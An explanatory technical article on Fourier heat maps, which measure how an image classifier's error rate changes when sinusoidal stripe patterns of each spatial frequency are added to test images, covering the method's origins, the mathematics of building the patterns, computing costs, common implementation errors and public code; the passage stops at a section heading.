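# Fourier heat maps: measuring how sensitive an image classifier is to each spatial frequency

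## Spatial frequency, image perturbations and the origin of the method

A Fourier heat map shows how often an image classifier makes mistakes when different patterns of stripes are added to its input images. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to a class such as "cat" or "truck". The map is a square grid in which each cell stands for one pattern of regular stripes. Broad stripes are near the centre and fine stripes are towards the edges and corners, and the direction from the centre to a cell is the direction in which its stripes repeat. To fill a cell, an experimenter adds its stripes at a fixed strength to many test images and colours the cell by the classifier's error rate on the altered images. Blue usually stands for few errors and red for many.

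The map shows which stripe widths and directions a classifier tolerates and which ones make it fail. For example, a small blue patch in a red field means that the classifier works on images with very broad stripes but fails with nearly all finer ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) named the map in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* and drew it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

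### Frequencies in a digital image

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Two common units for images are cycles per image, which counts the full light-and-dark repeats across the picture, and cycles per pixel, which is that count divided by the width in pixels. Four cycles across a 32-pixel image make 0.125 cycles per pixel, so each repeat is 8 pixels wide. Across 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs, in 1,000 classes), four cycles make about 0.018 cycles per pixel, with repeats 56 pixels wide. Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image, often only a few pixels across, so the first layer receives very different inputs in the two cases. Comparisons of maps across image sizes therefore have to state the unit. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of vision networks on scientific images,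 uses cycles per image, in seven bands centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112.

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites an image as a weighted sum of sinusoidal stripe patterns. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as a change of basis: the weights on the sinusoids hold exactly the same information as the pixel values. For one colour channel $X$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the weight at horizontal frequency $k$ and vertical frequency $l$ is

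$$F[k,l] = \sum_{y=0}^{H-1}\sum_{x=0}^{W-1} \frac{X[y,x]}{\sqrt{HW}}\; \exp\left(-2\pi i\left(\frac{kx}{W} + \frac{ly}{H}\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ numbers the columns and $y$ the rows. A colour image has three transforms, one each for red, green and blue. The factor $1/\sqrt{HW}$ makes the sum of the squared weights equal to the sum of the squared pixel values. Some texts, such as MIT's lecture slides *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), divide by $HW$ instead, and others omit the factor. The choice doesn't affect the image, but a script that mixes two conventions will produce sinusoids of the wrong amplitude.

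Each weight is a complex number, with an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where their peaks fall relative to the edge of the image). Amplitude and phase carry different information. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) repeat a classic demonstration by combining the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph, and the result looks like a noisy bird.

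At $k = l = 0$ the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so $F[0,0]$ is the mean brightness of the channel times $\sqrt{HW}$. This is the constant or zero-frequency component, the only nonzero component of a uniformly grey image. Software normally stores it in the corner of the array. Plots of spectra place it at the centre so that frequency increases outwards in every direction, and Fourier heat maps use the same layout. The cell three steps across and four steps up from the centre of a CIFAR-10 map represents stripes with three cycles horizontally and four vertically. These stripes have five cycles per image along the direction in which they repeat, or one every 6.4 pixels.

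A pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark, so the highest frequency along either axis is 0.5 cycles per pixel, called the Nyquist frequency. This is 16 cycles per image for a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 112 for a 224-pixel image. Any higher frequency appears as a lower one. For example, a cosine with 17 cycles across 32 pixels has the same pixel values as one with 15. The finest patterns are in the corners of the map, where the horizontal and vertical frequencies both reach their limit, and the pattern in the extreme corner is a one-pixel checkerboard.

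Half of the map repeats the other half. If we replace $(k,l)$ by $(-k,-l)$ in the formula, the exponent changes sign, and because the pixel values are real numbers the whole sum turns into its complex conjugate:

$$F[-k,-l] = \overline{F[k,l]}$$

The two weights have the same amplitude and opposite phases, so the two complex exponentials add up to a real cosine, although neither is a real image on its own. This is why one set of stripes belongs to two cells on opposite sides of the centre. One of the striped images in the MIT slides, for instance, fits $(3,-4)$ and $(-3,4)$ equally well. The cells $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$ represent different patterns, with stripes that lean in opposite directions. A 32 by 32 map has 1,024 cells but only 514 distinct frequencies, since 1,020 of the cells form pairs and 4 are their own mirror images. Because the map's size is even, its frequencies run from −16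 to 15, and the zero-frequency cell is half a cell away from the geometric centre.

Photographs have their energy concentrated at low frequencies. According to Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, the power of natural images at frequency $w$ falls roughly as $A/|w|^{2-\eta}$, where $A$ and $\eta$ vary with the type of image and $\eta$ is usually small. With $\eta = 0$, each doubling of the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, so stripes at 16 cycles per image have 1/256 of the power of stripes at one cycle. Yin and colleagues averaged the amplitudes over the CIFAR-10 validation images and found the same concentration at low frequencies.

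For this reason they use "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" relative to photographs. Random pixel noise has equal energy at all frequencies on average, but it counts as high-frequency compared with a photograph. The steep fall also means that stripes of a fixed strength are a small addition to what an image already contains at frequencies near the centre of the heat map, but a very large one near the edge.

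### Perturbations and training

A perturbation is a change added to an image, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms. Changing every pixel of a 32 by 32 channel by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 but an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.2, because the small changes add up over 1,024 pixels. An $\ell_2$ norm is therefore hard to interpret without the image size, as is an $\ell_\infty$ norm without the pixel scale. Papers often write the $\ell_\infty$ norm as a fraction of 255, the top value in an ordinary image file.

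Most published maps compare networks with different training. Three regimes come up again and again:

- **Standard training** uses ordinary images with only random flips and crops. For CIFAR-10, Jo and Bengio pad each image with zeros to 40 by 40 pixels, cut out a random 32 by 32 square, and mirror some of the images left to right. Many papers call this natural training.
- **Training with Gaussian noise** adds an independent random number to every pixel. In the version of Yin and colleagues the noise level itself varies, with a standard deviation drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 or 0.4 for ImageNet. They then clip the pixels back to the range from 0 to 1.
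- **Adversarial training** uses adversarial examples, which are images with a small change that someone has computed in order to make the network fail. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the network's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), so the perturbation has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\epsilon$. The network trains on such images with their correct labels.

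Jo and Bengio treat adversarial training as a form of data augmentation and warn that robustness to adversarial examples generated by one method does not guarantee robustness to those generated by another. More generally, any claim that a network is robust should state what it is robust to.

Researchers also test networks on common corruptions, the kinds of changes that cameras, weather and file compression produce. The usual test sets are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made both by applying noise, blur, snow, fog, lower contrast, JPEG compression and other alterations to existing test images at five levels of severity. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) averages over 19 corruption types for CIFAR-10-C and 15 for ImageNet-C, while the CIFAR-10-C results of Yin and colleagues cover 15. The two papers' average accuracies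 on CIFAR-10-C would therefore not be directly comparable even if the networks were the same.

Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Ricci and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on both ordinary patches and patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. Early in training, the network did about equally well on both sets, so it must have been using amplitudes. Later, its performance on the swapped patches got worse relative to the ordinary ones as it came to use phases too. This order came from how gradient-based training works on images of this kind; the labels did not require it. A Fourier heat map measures a finished network, which the images, architecture and training procedure have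 all shaped, and it is harder to say how far their effects can be separated.

### Where the method came from

Work on the Fourier heat map grew out of a puzzle about convolutional networks in the 2010s. The networks classified new test images very accurately, but tiny adversarial changes that hardly affect human recognition could make them fail. Jo and Bengio proposed that the networks relied on surface statistics, which are regularities that training and test images share, such as the typical frequency content of photographs. A network could use these to do well on the test set without learning much about the objects.

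To check this, they made filtered copies of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. One copy kept only the low frequencies, within a radius of 11 cycles per image for CIFAR-10. Another set a random tenth of the frequencies to zero. People could still recognise the objects in both. A 200-layer network trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.2% of unfiltered test images and 23.4% of low-frequency ones. The largest gap, 28 percentage points, came from a network trained on the randomly filtered images, which misclassified 5.9% of randomly filtered test images and 34.2% of low-frequency ones. A 92-layer network had nearly the same gap, so the extra depth did not help. Training on all three versions together reduced the gap to about 2 points, though Jo and Bengio doubted that this meant the network had learned about objects.

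Their experiment showed that frequency content matters to these networks, but it deleted whole groups of frequencies from the image. It did not test frequencies individually or measure the effect of adding signal at a single frequency. Two groups made these measurements at about the same time, for unrelated reasons.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) studied universal adversarial perturbations in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, published at a computer vision conference in 2019. These perturbations are single patterns that change a network's predictions on a large share of all images. Earlier methods found them by long optimisation over every pixel. Tsuzuku and Sato wanted to know which directions such patterns take, and the mathematics of convolution led them to sinusoids. That reduced the search from tens of thousands of pixel values to two whole numbers, the horizontal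 and vertical frequency, which made it feasible to try every pair and arrange the results in a grid as a heat map.

Yin and colleagues began with a finding from the robustness literature that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both improved accuracy on noisy images and many blurred ones, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. For the most severe contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. They suspected that the frequency content of the corruptions explained the difference, so they measured each network's error one frequency at a time. They describe Tsuzuku and Sato's work as concurrent, and both groups had noticed that a single strong sinusoid can greatly reduce a network's accuracy while people still recognise the image.

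The two maps are close to identical in construction, but a reader who puts them side by side without checking the conventions will misread one of them:

| | Tsuzuku and Sato | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a cell | Flip rate: share of images whose predicted class changes (they call it the fool ratio) | Error rate: share of images with a wrong prediction |
| Size of the sinusoid on CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ norm of 10/255 | $\ell_2$ norm of 4 |
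| Images per cell on CIFAR-10 | One randomly chosen minibatch | 1,000 randomly chosen test images |
| Centre of the map | High frequencies | Low frequencies |

Later work has mostly kept Yin and colleagues' layout and name for the map. Researchers still use it, often to check a new training method. *FastDINOv2* (2025) applies it to a network trained on unlabeled images, with a schedule that starts with coarse image content. Ueno and colleagues use it to compare full networks with pruned ones that have lost 90% of their weights. They calculate the percentage increase in error after pruning for each cell, then report the average over the low frequencies, the high frequencies and the whole map.

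## Building the sinusoids and computing the map

To compute a Fourier heat map we need a trained classifier, test images with known classes and pixel values between 0 and 1, and a perturbation norm $v$, which is the $\ell_2$ length of the sinusoid in each colour channel. The computation is a loop over frequencies:

1. Choose a horizontal frequency $k$ and a vertical frequency $l$.
2. Build the Fourier basis function $U_{k,l}$, a sinusoidal pattern with the height and width of the image and an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.
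3. Multiply the pattern by $v$.
4. For each image and each colour channel, draw a sign $r$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
5. Add $r\,v\,U_{k,l}$ to the channel.
6. Clip the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
7. Apply the classifier's usual normalisation and classify the images.
8. Write the share of wrong predictions into the cell $(k,l)$ and into its mirror image $(-k,-l)$.
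9. Repeat from step 1 until every cell has a value.
10. Shift the array so that zero frequency is at the centre.

For one channel $X$, steps 3 to 5 amount to the formula of Yin and colleagues:

$$\tilde{X}_{k,l} = X + r\,v\,U_{k,l}$$

The sign $r$ is either $-1$ or $1$. If a script instead draws $r$ uniformly from the interval between them, the perturbation's strength varies from image to image and its average norm falls to $v/2$. A channel-aligned map omits step 4 and uses the same pattern in red, green and blue. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) shows both kinds of map for CIFAR-10, and they differ visibly.

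Clipping is also optional. Soklaski and colleagues clip, as do Tsuzuku and Sato, but the formula of Yin and colleagues does not include it. Clipping keeps pixel values within the range that an ordinary image file can hold, but the perturbation is then no longer a pure sinusoid in very bright or dark areas. Anyone publishing a map should therefore report whether they carried out step 6. They should also report the error rate on the unaltered images, because an 8% error rate in a cell is a doubling for a network that starts at 4% but no change for one that starts at 8%.

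### Two definitions of the same pattern

Yin and colleagues define $U_{k,l}$ through its Fourier transform. It is any real-valued pattern with norm 1 whose transform is zero everywhere except at $(k,l)$ and its mirror image. Soklaski and colleagues write the pattern out as a cosine. In the notation of the transform above, their formula is

$$U_{k,l}[y,x] = A\cos(\theta - \varphi), \qquad \theta = 2\pi\left(\frac{kx}{W} + \frac{ly}{H}\right)$$

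where $\varphi$ is the phase and $A$ is the amplitude that makes the norm equal to 1. Their own version multiplies the frequency by the distance along the direction of the wave. For square images this is the same thing. For rectangular ones the direction has to be that of $(k/W,\, l/H)$ and not of $(k,l)$, or the stripes will not complete a whole number of cycles across the image.

To see that the cosine meets the first definition, split it into two complex exponentials:

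$$A\cos(\theta-\varphi) = \frac{A}{2}e^{-i\varphi}e^{i\theta} + \frac{A}{2}e^{i\varphi}e^{-i\theta}$$

The first has frequency $(k,l)$ and the second $(-k,-l)$. Exponentials of different frequencies on the pixel grid are orthogonal, meaning that the product of one with the complex conjugate of another sums to zero over the image. So the transform picks out these two and nothing else. With $N = HW$ pixels, the two non-zero weights are

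$$F[k,l] = \frac{A\sqrt{N}}{2}e^{-i\varphi}, \qquad F[-k,-l] = \frac{A\sqrt{N}}{2}e^{i\varphi}$$

The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose a real pattern has only two non-zero weights. By the mirror symmetry of real images they must be complex conjugates, $c$ and $\bar{c}$. The inverse transform gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(c\,e^{i\theta} + \bar{c}\,e^{-i\theta}\right) = \frac{2|c|}{\sqrt{N}}\cos(\theta + \arg c)$$

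which is the cosine of Soklaski and colleagues with $\varphi = -\arg c$. They call the two definitions identical, and this is right as long as the phase is free. The definition through the transform fixes the frequency and the norm but allows any phase, so a whole family of shifted patterns fits each cell and the programmer has to pick one.

Tsuzuku and Sato chose $\varphi = -\pi/4$ by giving the two exponentials the coefficients $1+i$ and $1-i$. In their pseudocode, the letter $i$ stands for the square root of $-1$ in these coefficients and for the frequency elsewhere in the same line. Their size parameter $\epsilon$ multiplies a pattern whose peak is $2\sqrt{2}/n$ on an $n \times n$ image, or 0.088 for CIFAR-10. Someone who copies the line literally would therefore have to set $\epsilon$ to about 0.44 to get the $\ell_\infty$ norm of 10/255 that they report for CIFAR-10.

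### Amplitude

The amplitude follows from the requirement that the squared pixel values sum to 1. Since $\cos^2(\theta-\varphi) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cos(2\theta - 2\varphi)$, and the second term sums to zero over whole cycles, the sum is $A^2N/2$. Therefore

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

and the stripes change a pixel by at most $v\sqrt{2/N}$.

A 32 by 32 image has $N = 1{,}024$, so $A = 0.0442$. At $v = 4$, the norm that Yin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the largest change is 0.177, or 45 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Take the cell with four horizontal cycles and no vertical ones, with a phase of $\pi/4$. Along each row, the first eight pixels change by

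$$0.125,\; 0.177,\; 0.125,\; 0,\; -0.125,\; -0.177,\; -0.125,\; 0$$

and this sequence repeats four times. Its squares add up to 0.125, so a row contributes 0.5 and the 32 rows contribute 16, the square of 4. Over three channels the total $\ell_2$ norm is $4\sqrt{3}$, or about 6.9. A paper that measures the norm over the whole colour image and one that measures it per channel will thus use different numbers for the same perturbation. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used $v = 15.7$ on 224 by 224 images, which gives a largest change of 0.099, or 25 steps out of 255, in spite of the larger norm.

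The derivation fails at the four self-mirrored frequencies of a 32 by 32 grid, which are the uniform pattern, one-pixel vertical stripes, one-pixel horizontal stripes and the one-pixel checkerboard. At these frequencies, $\theta$ is a multiple of $\pi$ at every pixel, so $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$ equals either $\cos\varphi$ or $-\cos\varphi$. All pixels therefore change by the same magnitude, which must be $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $\sqrt{2/N}$ for the pattern to have a norm of 1. At $v = 4$, each pixel changes by 0.125, or about 32 steps out of 255.

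These four patterns also disappear if $\cos\varphi = 0$, at a phase of a quarter or three quarters of a cycle. A script that then divides by the norm divides by zero or, more often, by a tiny rounding error, and fills the cell with meaningless noise. A phase of $\pi/4$ avoids this. An experiment in *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial* (2026) also has to treat these frequencies separately. It swaps neighbouring weights in an image's transform, moving each weight together with its mirror partner and leaving the self-mirrored ones in place.

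The simplest method is to compute the cosine without an amplitude and divide it by its norm, which gives the right result in both cases. A test of the code should check the norm rather than the peak, because the crest of the wave can fall between pixels. For example, with eight horizontal cycles and a phase of $\pi/4$, every pixel changes by exactly 0.125 at $v = 4$, and none reaches the wave's amplitude of 0.177.

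### Number of cells and computing cost

The loop needs only one cell from each mirrored pair. If $s$ of the $N$ frequencies are their own mirror images, there are $(N+s)/2$ distinct cells, or 514 for a 32 by 32 map. Soklaski and colleagues give an upper bound of $d_1(\lfloor d_2/2\rfloor + 1)$ for a $d_1$ by $d_2$ image, or 544 here. Fourier software returns a half-spectrum of this size for real images. That half-spectrum includes 30 duplicates, 15 each in the columns for the zero and highest horizontal frequencies.

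For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues showed only the central 63 by 63 frequencies in their main results. That square has an odd width and only one self-mirrored cell, the one at its centre, which leaves $(3{,}969+1)/2 = 1{,}985$ distinct cells. The cost is the number of distinct cells times the number of images:

| Map | Distinct cells | Images per cell | Classifications | Time at 2,000 images per second |
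|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random sample | 514 | 1,000 | 514,000 | 4 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, whole test set | 514 | 10,000 | 5.1 million | 43 minutes |
| ImageNet, central 63 by 63 | 1,985 | 50,000 | 99 million | 14 hours |
| ImageNet, full 224 by 224 | 25,090 | 50,000 | 1.25 billion | 7 days |

The first row matches the CIFAR-10 map of Yin and colleagues, and the third matches their main ImageNet map. Soklaski and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 test set at four norms, so they needed about 20 million classifications per network for each way of combining the channels. The speed in the last column is an assumption that makes the rows comparable, but small images will usually run faster than large ones.

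On ImageNet, it helps to load each batch of images once and run through all the frequencies before loading the next, because otherwise the computer decodes every photograph 1,985 times. Tsuzuku and Sato point out that Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next frequency to try, can find the most damaging frequency with fewer queries than a complete map requires.

### Implementation errors and their symptoms

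Most mistakes in the script still produce a plausible coloured square, so it is worth knowing what each one does to the map.

**Clipping.** At an amplitude of 0.177, clipping has no effect on pixels between 0.177 and 0.823. On a pure white area it removes the bright half of every cycle. For amplitude $a$, and with the phase included in $\theta$, what remains is

$$\min(a\cos\theta,\,0) = -\frac{a}{\pi} + \frac{a}{2}\cos\theta - \frac{2a}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta + \dots$$

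This pattern has half the energy of the original, so on an entirely white image the norm drops from 4 to about 2.8. Only half of the remaining energy is at the chosen frequency. About 40% is uniform darkening, and most of the rest is at twice that frequency. The same happens on a black area, except that the uniform change is brightening.

The doubled frequency is a particular problem near the edge of the map. Doubling 15 cycles gives 30, which look the same as 2 on a 32-pixel grid, so a cell for very fine stripes partly measures the effect of very broad ones. Photographs usually have few pure white or black pixels, so clipping affects them less. But Tsuzuku and Sato also applied their clipped sinusoids to MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on a black background, where clipping affects most of the image.

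Clipping makes the error rate depend on how bright the images are. The Fourier transform of the difference between the clipped and original images shows how clipping changed the perturbation. A pure sinusoid gives one mirrored pair of peaks, and clipping adds others. The norm of the difference shows how much of the intended norm $v$ remains after clipping.

**Adding the sinusoid after normalisation.** Most classifiers subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. In their training pipeline, Soklaski and colleagues do this after adding the perturbation, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If the sinusoid is added after normalisation instead, it isn't divided by the standard deviation. Its norm in pixel units is then $v$ times the standard deviation, which here is 2 instead of 4, and the network looks more robust than it is. If the script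 also clips the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1, everything darker than mid-grey turns mid-grey and the error rate is high in every cell. A run with $v = 0$ reveals the clipping, because every cell should then equal the clean error rate, but it doesn't reveal the wrong order. Undoing the normalisation on the network's input and measuring the norm of the change does. This check also detects images on a scale from 0 to 255, where a norm of 4 is so weak that the whole map stays close to the clean error rate.

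Without the shift in step 10, the blue patch that standard training produces at the centre of a CIFAR-10 map breaks into four pieces in the corners. The usual remedy is `fftshift`. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) applies PyTorch's version to the spectra of image corruptions to match the layout of Yin and colleagues. The inverse function is `ifftshift`. If the map has an odd width, calling `fftshift` a second time instead leaves everything one cell off. The plot should also have the first row at the top, like the image itself. Some plotting functions put it at the bottom, which swaps the two diagonal directions.

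**Resizing after perturbing.** Changing the image's size after step 5 changes the sinusoid that reaches the network. If a script perturbs a 256-pixel image and then crops it to the central 224 pixels, as is common for ImageNet, 20 cycles across the original become 17.5 across the crop. Because 17.5 is not a whole number, the energy spreads over several neighbouring cells. Shrinking a 448-pixel image to 224 pixels with a smoothing filter removes nearly everything above 112 cycles, so the outer cells fall back to the clean error rate. Training with noise produces the same pattern by making the network robust to high frequencies, so telling the two apart requires inspecting the array that enters the first layer.

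**An asymmetric map.** Every cell should match its mirror image. If the script computes both separately, random signs and different image samples cause small differences. With independent samples of 1,000 images and an error rate near 50%, the difference between two mirror cells has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. A fixed phase can also cause small differences, because $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$ and $\cos(-\theta-\varphi)$ give the same stripes at different positions unless $\varphi$ is 0 or $\pi$. Larger or systematic differences usually come from an indexing error. Copying each value to its mirror cell, as in step 8, makes the map symmetric but would hide such an error, so the first run should compute both halves.

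The partner of array position $(l,k)$, counted from zero before the shift, is $((H-l) \bmod H,\ (W-k) \bmod W)$. The comparison is easy to get wrong on a map of even width, because rotating a shifted 32 by 32 map by 180 degrees puts every cell one step away from its partner. Removing the first row and column, which hold the frequency $-16$, lines up the remaining 31 by 31 cells.

### Public code

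Three public programs cover all or part of the procedure. Yin and colleagues released part of their implementation in the `frequency_analysis` folder of Google Research's code repository, and GitVerse's *Generate Fourier heat maps of image classification models* has a copy of the documentation. The Responsible AI Toolbox from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Soklaski and colleagues work, has a function that generates the patterns, described in rAI-toolbox's *rai_toolbox.augmentations.fourier.generate_fourier_bases*. The GitHub user gatheluck wrote an unofficial PyTorch version, with instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *FourierHeatmap*.

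| | `frequency_analysis` | `generate_fourier_bases` | `FourierHeatmap` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | No setting, but accepts the user's own patterns | $\pi/4$ by default, with an optional shift | No documented setting |
| Sign | Optional random signs, with a seed | Left to the user | No documented setting |
| Scaling | $\ell_2$ norm, as `perturb_norm` | Norm of 1, for the user to multiply by $v$ | $\ell_2$ norm, as `eps` |
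| Clipping | Optional lower and upper limits | Left to the user | No documented setting |
| Cells for a 32 by 32 image | 32 by 32 | The 514 distinct ones | 31 by 31 |

The Google code uses TensorFlow 1 sessions and placeholders, so it needs some adaptation for current models. The user chooses the error measure, which can be accuracy or a loss. A map of accuracy reverses the colours of a map of error rates. The code averages the measure across batches, so a small last batch gets too much weight unless the batch size divides the number of images evenly. It can also map how far the output of each layer moves. The `relative_scale` option scales each layer map so that its largest value is 1, so these maps can't be used to compare how strongly two networks respond.

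Users who want a different phase in the Google code have to pass in all the patterns as one array. This array has about a million numbers for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 billion for the full spectrum of a 224 by 224 image. The larger array takes 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a script for ImageNet should build each pattern only when it needs it.

gatheluck's program has default settings for CIFAR-10, with a norm of 4.0 and all available test images instead of a sample of 1,000. Its 31 by 31 map is the size that remains without the row and column at $-16$, and would have 481 distinct cells. The code that adds the sinusoid is in the same class as the rest of the image preprocessing. Anyone who writes a new class for their own data therefore has to get the order of perturbation and normalisation right themselves.

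The toolbox's generator returns only the patterns, but rAI-toolbox's *Augmentations* also lists a function, `create_heatmaps`, that takes a whole dataset loader. The generator's documentation shows all five distinct patterns for a 3 by 3 grid, which is enough to check the formulas above. The uniform pattern is 0.33 everywhere, which matches $1/\sqrt{9}$. The striped patterns contain 0.33, 0.12 and −0.46, which are $\sqrt{2/9}$ times the cosines of −45, 75 and 195 degrees. So the phase is already $\pi/4$ when the phase argument is zero, its default.

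This may explain why Soklaski and colleagues give the phase as $\pi/4$ in the main text but as three quarters of a cycle for the test maps in the appendix. If three quarters of a cycle is the whole phase, the four self-mirrored patterns vanish. If it is the argument passed to the toolbox, the toolbox adds its built-in $\pi/4$, so both statements can be true and no pattern vanishes. Anyone trying to reproduce a published map exactly would do better to compare the patterns themselves, because the stated phase may leave out the software's built-in offset.

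## What one cell measures, and how phase, sign and colour change it

The error rate in a cell depends on how far the stripes move the classifier's score, and on how far each image's score can move before the prediction becomes wrong. Both are hard to calculate for a deep network, but take only a few lines of algebra for a linear classifier with two classes. The result explains most of the effects of phase, sign and colour on a heat map.

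### A linear classifier in full

A linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Let $W_c$ be the array of weights for colour channel $c$, with the same height and width as the image $X$. The score is

$$f(X) = b + \sum_c \sum_{y,x} W_c[y,x]\,X_c[y,x]$$

where $b$ is a constant. A positive score means the first class and a negative score the second. The margin $m$ of an image is its score if it belongs to the first class, and minus its score if it belongs to the second. So a correct prediction has a positive margin, and the margin is the distance the score can move in the wrong direction before the prediction fails.

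Now add $r_c\,v\,U_{k,l}$ to each channel. Because the classifier is linear, the score of every image shifts by the same amount:

$$\Delta = v\sum_c r_c \sum_{y,x} W_c[y,x]\,U_{k,l}[y,x]$$

The inner sum is easier to work out in the frequency domain. Take the Fourier transform of the weights, as if they were an image, and write its value at $(k,l)$ as $|\hat W_c|\,e^{i\alpha_c}$, where $\alpha_c$ is the weight phase. A transform scaled by $1/\sqrt{HW}$ preserves sums of products. The transform of $U_{k,l}$ has only two non-zero values, $e^{-i\varphi}/\sqrt{2}$ at $(k,l)$ and its complex conjugate at $(-k,-l)$, so the inner sum has two terms:

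$$\frac{|\hat W_c|}{\sqrt 2}\left(e^{i(\alpha_c+\varphi)} + e^{-i(\alpha_c+\varphi)}\right) = \sqrt{2}\,|\hat W_c|\cos(\varphi+\alpha_c)$$

The shift is therefore

$$\Delta = \sqrt{2}\,v\sum_c r_c\,|\hat W_c|\cos(\varphi+\alpha_c)$$

At the four self-mirrored frequencies the factor $\sqrt 2$ disappears, and the phase can only change the sign of the shift.

An image ends up on the wrong side if the shift goes against its class and exceeds its margin. The cell is the probability of this over the test images and the random signs. To put numbers on it, suppose that the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that all three channels share one random sign. Half of the images then move by $s = |\Delta|$ towards the wrong class and half move by $s$ away from it. With $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, the error rate is

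$$E(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(s-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(-s-2)$$

| Shift $s$ | Error if pushed towards the wrong class | Error if pushed away from it | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The formula does not include the images' own content at $(k,l)$. A linear classifier can have a large weight at a frequency where photographs contain almost nothing, and the cell will be red even though the classifier gets no useful information from that frequency. The cell therefore measures sensitivity to a frequency rather than reliance on it.

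A cell's error depends on the margins as well as the weights. Suppose a second classifier's margins have mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Its error on unaltered images is the same 2.3%, but a shift of 2 raises it to only 8%, compared with 25% for the first classifier. A map that is bluer all over may therefore only mean that the scores are more spread out relative to the weights. Within one map, all cells share the same margins, so a redder cell means a larger shift, at least until the errors level off near 50%. Whether they get that high depends on the choice of $v$.

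### Why the error stops at one half here

In the example, no shift takes the error past 50%. A correctly classified image can fail with only one of the two signs, since the other sign pushes its score further into the correct side. Rearranging the error rate for any distribution of margins gives

$$E(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + P(m < -s) - P(m > s)\right]$$

It exceeds one half only if the classifier gets more images wrong by more than $s$ than it gets right by more than $s$, which would be unusual.

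A fixed sign gives the same error as a random sign when the two classes are equally common and have the same margins, because a shift that raises the error on one class lowers it on the other. The errors differ when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the test images belong to one class, a very strong sinusoid of fixed sign gives an error of either 10% or 90%, depending on which class it pushes predictions towards, while a random sign gives 50%.

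A linear classifier with ten classes has ten scores, and the sinusoid shifts each by a different amount. If $v$ is large enough, the classifier assigns every image to the class whose score shifts up the most. With the sign reversed, it assigns every image to the class whose score had shifted down the most. Images from these two classes are misclassified half the time, and images from the other eight are always misclassified, so the error is $(8 + 2 \times \tfrac12)/10$, or 90%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has the same error. For 100 classes, the error is 99%.

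Networks reach these levels in practice. With standard training, Soklaski and colleagues report that the worst cell has an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, its 100-class counterpart, at norms of 3 and 4. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues found sinusoids that raise the error above 90%.

Nonlinear responses can also raise the error above the limit of one half, even with two classes. Many units in a network output zero for all negative inputs, and a pair of such units with opposite weights responds to stripes of either sign, so both signs can push the score the same way. When the classes are balanced, this alone raises the error only to 50%, because images of the favoured class are still classified correctly. For the error to go higher, the direction of the push has to depend on the image. Suppose the score is $a(X)\,(1 - Q)$, where $a(X)$ is a good linear score and $Q$ is the energy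 at one frequency, close to zero in ordinary images. Stripes with $Q = 2$ reverse every prediction, so an error of 2.3% becomes 97.7%.

For small perturbations, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier around each image, with the gradient of its score in place of $W_c$. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* takes the Fourier transform of this kind of gradient directly. The effect of phase differs from the linear case because the gradient changes from image to image, and $|\hat W_c|$ and $\alpha_c$ change with it.

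### A fixed phase can miss a sensitive frequency

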